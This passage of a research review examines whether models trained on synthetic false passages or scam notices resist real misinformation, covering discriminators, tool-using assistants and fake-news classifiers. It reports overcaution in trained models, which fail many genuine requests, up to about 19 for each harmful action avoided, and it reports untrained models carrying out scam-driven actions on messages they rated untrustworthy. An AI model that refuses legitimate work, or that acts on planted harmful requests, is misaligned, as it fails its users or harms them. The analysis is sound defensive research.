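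The discriminator's labels also helped GPT-3.5. When Hong and colleagues added them to its prompt, its average exact match rose from 40.1% to 43.9% with substituted passages and from 29.7% to 35.0% with MacNoise passages on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 was poor at finding the false passages itself. With about 24% of the MacNoise passages altered, it flagged half of the altered ones, and 26% of everything it flagged was altered, close to what flagging passages at random would achieve. GPT-3.5 is a 2022 model, and current ones would surely do better. Still, the experiment shows that labels from a small trained model can help a larger model resist false passages without retraining.

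Skepticism carried over less easily when the method of falsification changed. Hong and colleagues trained discriminators on substituted passages, on MacNoise passages, or on both, and tested them on each kind. The discriminator trained on both coped with both, and they conclude that a reader needs training on both kinds to handle both. This is rather discouraging because the two kinds are so similar. They start from the same Wikipedia passages and questions, and most MacNoise passages are little more than tidied-up substitutions. If skepticism doesn't carry over reliably between them, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a misleading Reddit post, which differs from both much more.

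Some evidence suggests that the skepticism does carry over. RAAT's reader, trained on substituted passages, held up fairly well against the machine-written passages in ATM's tests and beat ATM on TriviaQA. Its training context always included the gold passage, so it may have learned to compare passages, which a discriminator can't do if it sees them one at a time.

### Real scams

None of the studies cited here trains a question-answering reader on synthetic false passages and then tests it on real misleading text, such as the passages in DRUID or RAGuard. The closest experiment with real falsehoods involves assistants that use tools.

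Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 249 false notices written by language models and 249 genuine ones. In each training example, the user shows the model a message, lists four actions the model can take (submit a form, send a payment, share a message or schedule an event), and asks for one of them. In one false notice, a university closes without warning and students must reapply for financial aid by 5 PM that day or lose it. The target, as for all 249 false notices, is to take no action and reply that the message shows signs of being false or a scam. In the genuine counterpart, the university announces registration for a volunteer fair, and the target is to submit the form.

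They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, 104 from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages. They also trained a control model on genuine notices only, for the same number of steps as the model trained on false notices. The figures for both are averages over three training runs.

| Model and test | Harmful action, untrained | Harmful action, control | Harmful action, trained on false notices | Genuine request done correctly, control | Genuine request done correctly, trained on false notices |
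|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates credibility first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rates credibility first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

These effects are large and were measured on real attacks. Prompting the same models helped much less. A message containing a warning, a sample of misinformation and a rebuttal lowered harmful actions from 77.5% to 56.4% for Llama, and hardly at all for Gemma. Combining this message with the training lowered them further, to 12.9% and 7.4%, but the models then completed only about three quarters of genuine requests.

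The control explains part of the contrast. Training on genuine requests alone made the models more willing to do whatever a message asked, so the false notices look more protective when measured against the control than against the untrained model. For Llama with a rating, the reduction is 70 points against the control and 50 against the untrained model. The comparison with the control isolates what the false notices contributed, but someone deciding whether to train a model at all would care more about the comparison with the untrained model.

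Protection depended heavily on asking the model to rate the message's credibility before making the request. Without that step, Llama still carried out 70.9% of the attacks, and its three training runs varied so much that the data are consistent with no benefit over the control. The training examples contained no rating question, so the models were, oddly, better protected in the conversation that looked less like their training. The question seems to make models more careful. It also made Gemma fail on more genuine requests, 16% when it had rated the message first and 1% when it hadn't.

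Models can rate a message untrustworthy and still act on it. Before training, the five models that Kanaan and colleagues tested carried out between 27% and 99% of the harmful requests whose messages they had rated untrustworthy. Learning to recognize a falsehood is therefore separate from learning to behave accordingly. The same was true when the discriminator flagged passages correctly but the reader still answered wrongly.

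The experiment tests tool use, not question answering. Its model has one message in front of it and can always refuse, whereas a reader has several passages, must decide which to believe, and gets no credit for declining when one of them holds the answer. The attacks were also only partly real. Kanaan and colleagues replaced the links with placeholders, supplied the user's request, and used the same conversation and four tools as in training.

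### Fake-news classifiers

Researchers have studied transfer from synthetic to real falsehoods far more in fake-news classification than with retrieval-augmented readers. This evidence is indirect because a classifier labels articles real or fake rather than answering questions, but both tasks require a model trained on machine-written text to handle human-written lies.

In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B list the facts in real articles about COVID-19, change some of them and rewrite the articles to match. They mixed the rewritten articles into a collection of about 2,500 real and fake articles. When the test set also contained synthetic fakes, one classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose steadily with the synthetic share of its training data, from 0.53 with no synthetic articles to 0.70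 with 90%.

The improvement disappeared in tests on ordinary real and fake news. Conventional classifiers lost an average of 7.1% of their F1 score after training with synthetic articles. BERT, a small language model, scored 0.778 without synthetic training data, 0.789 when a tenth of the data was synthetic, 0.734 at a fifth, and 0.432 at three tenths, one half and nine tenths. The identical scores suggest that it was giving every article the same label. The large drops are therefore evidence of failed training more than of poor transfer.

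The synthetic articles were also strange. In one, Greta Thunberg asks young activists to take a traditional tea break with a product called StressFreeTea. In another text, a tweet about the start of vaccination announces "decontamination" instead. It isn't surprising that training on these didn't help with real propaganda about vaccines. A stronger model would write better fakes, which Sittar and colleagues expect would narrow the gap.

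In *MegaFake*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) worked on a much larger scale, generating about 129,000 fake and 42,000 legitimate articles with each of two language models. They based the articles on two existing collections, GossipCop (celebrities) and PolitiFact (politics). Six small classifiers trained on the machine-written GossipCop articles were 49.9% to 52.0% accurate on the human-written originals, where guessing would score 50%. The range for PolitiFact was 52.1% to 53.6%. Larger fine-tuned models reached about 61% on PolitiFact, but only by calling nearly everything legitimate, and they caught fewer than 1 in 100 fake articles.

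Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in how people and machines deceive. The human-written fakes averaged 15 words per sentence, compared with 23 in the machine-written fakes, and a larger share of their words expressed emotion (5.4% versus 2.1%). A classifier trained to associate one of these styles with falsehood would fail to detect falsehoods written in the other.

The labels may be as much to blame. One of the dataset's four kinds of fake news includes true articles that a model rewrote in a sensational or emotional tone, with instructions not to change their meaning. Judging by the number of articles of each kind, these true stories make up about a quarter of the GossipCop-based "fakes". Training on them teaches a classifier to judge whether news is fake by its tone. This makes MegaFake weaker evidence about false text in general, and it shows how a careless definition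 of "false" can put true stories in a training set as fakes.

### Who wrote the true examples?

The most useful of these studies separates authorship from truth. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, collected human-written real news and human-written fake news, then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles and write fake ones. They trained classifiers on different combinations and measured accuracy on each of the four kinds. These are the results for the largest version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT:

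| Training data | Real, by people | Real, by ChatGPT | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news by people | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Real news by people, fake news by ChatGPT | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Real and fake news by ChatGPT | 85.4% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 99.5% |
| Equal parts of all four | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |

The classifier in the second row had mostly learned to detect ChatGPT, though it appears almost perfect when the test data look like its training data. It labeled as fake 80% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and accepted 88% of the lies that people had written.

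RbFT and Finetune-RAG also combine machine-written false passages with true ones from real documents, so the same thing may partly explain their readers' good scores. A reader can also use other cues, including its memory and the other passages, so it may not fail as badly.

When ChatGPT also wrote the true articles, as in the third row, the classifier could no longer use authorship as a cue. Accuracy on human-written fakes rose from 12% to 44%, and ChatGPT's true articles were no longer a problem. This supports using one writer for both kinds of passage, although the classifier still missed more than half of the human-written fakes. At least one artifact also remained, since Su and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fake articles were shorter and more uniform in length than the others.

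Transfer worked much better in the opposite direction, from human-written fakes to ChatGPT's. The classifier in the first row had seen nothing by ChatGPT, but it caught ChatGPT's fakes slightly more often than human ones. MegaFake's classifiers failed in both directions, though any classifier that correctly accepted its sensational true stories would be marked wrong. A prompting experiment fits the pattern that Su and colleagues found. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) catalogued the persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. They briefed GPT-4o-mini on these strategies and had it rate claims about events after its training. The average gap between its ratings of true claims and of false claims written by GPT-4o grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points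 on a seven-point scale.

The full briefing in that experiment included a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Without this reminder, the briefing made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at telling true claims from false ones on topics it had no prior knowledge of, because it trusted the true claims less. Adding the reminder made it better than it had been with no briefing. The equivalent of the reminder in a training set would be true passages that are emotional, urgent or one-sided. However, GPT-4o wrote all of the false claims and none of the true ones, so here too Gemini may have been responding partly to authorship.

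These results suggest why the scam training of Kanaan and colleagues worked when the fake-news training didn't. They had a genuine counterpart written for every false notice, so sounding synthetic was a poor sign that a notice was false. The generated notices also pressed people to act before a deadline, as real scammers do, whereas real propagandists don't promote StressFreeTea. If this explanation is right, the training should help less against a calm false sentence in an encyclopedia, which doesn't press anyone to act. It might also make the model distrust genuine urgent messages, such as a bank's fraud alert.

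Researchers should be able to give synthetic text more of the features of real misinformation. Su and colleagues mention a generator by Huang and colleagues that builds propaganda techniques into fake articles. This generator could supply the emotional language that MegaFake's articles lacked, though some of the true articles would need to use such language too.

### When few passages are false

A reader could recognize real falsehoods as well as synthetic ones and still reject too many true passages to be useful, because real collections contain many more true passages than training sets do. For example, on MacNoise, where about 25% of passages were false, Hong and colleagues' discriminator had a precision of 96.57% and a recall of 63.14%.

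If 2,500 of 10,000 passages are false, the discriminator flags 63.14% of them, or about 1,579. Its precision is 96.57%, so it must flag about 1,635 passages in total, including about 56 true ones. Its false-alarm rate is therefore about 0.75% of the 7,500 true passages.

Now let π be the share of false passages, *r* the recall and *e* the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*e*).

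If *r* and *e* stay the same while false passages become rarer, the results for 10,000 passages are:

| Share of passages that are false | False passages flagged | True passages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,579 | 56 | 97% |
| 10% | 631 | 67 | 90% |
| 1% | 63 | 74 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 75 | 8% |

When only 1% of passages are altered, about 46% of the discriminator's warnings are correct, although the discriminator itself has not changed. This figure is rough because Hong and colleagues' scores correspond to only seven false alarms among 968 unaltered passages. The true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

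The discriminator trained on substituted passages would probably do worse on different data. On TriviaQA, it had a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and a recall of 57.8%, so if 1% of passages were false, its precision would be about 18%. Su and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on human-written celebrity news and tested it on political news. Its accuracy on real articles fell from 84% to 31%, so it labeled more than two thirds of them fake. In the same test, the largest versions of BERT and DeBERTa lost about 40 and 30 points, while those of ELECTRA and ALBERT lost only 7 and 5. All five models had scored between 80% and 88% on real celebrity news, so those scores gave little indication of which models would fail on political news.

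The same arithmetic applies to the tool-using models. If 1 in 100 messages is an attack, then out of 10,000 messages, Gemma with a rating would avoid about 85 harmful actions and fail on about 1,600 genuine requests, or about 19 failures for each harmful action avoided. Llama would avoid 73 and fail on about 340, or about 5 failures for each. Preventing a stolen password may be worth 5 failed requests, but probably not 19.

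The harm from a false alarm depends on how the reader treats the flagged passage. A reader that discards the only gold passage loses the answer, but if it only gives the flagged passage less weight and another gold passage is present, its answer may not change. Training with a realistic share of false passages should also help, since the reader would learn to flag less readily, though it would miss more falsehoods. Hong and colleagues trained a separate discriminator for each share of false passages in their tests. They justify this by arguing that one could estimate how much of the web is misleading by sampling it.

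That estimate would depend on what counts as misleading. The discriminator's precision would look excellent at the rates of 20% to 35% that Hsu and colleagues found for Wikipedia passages. But nobody altered those passages, and most are presumably accurate about something else. Hong and colleagues labeled passages only by whether they had been altered, so any that were misleading to begin with were labeled as true. This trained their discriminator to accept the kind of false passage that an ordinary search returns most often.
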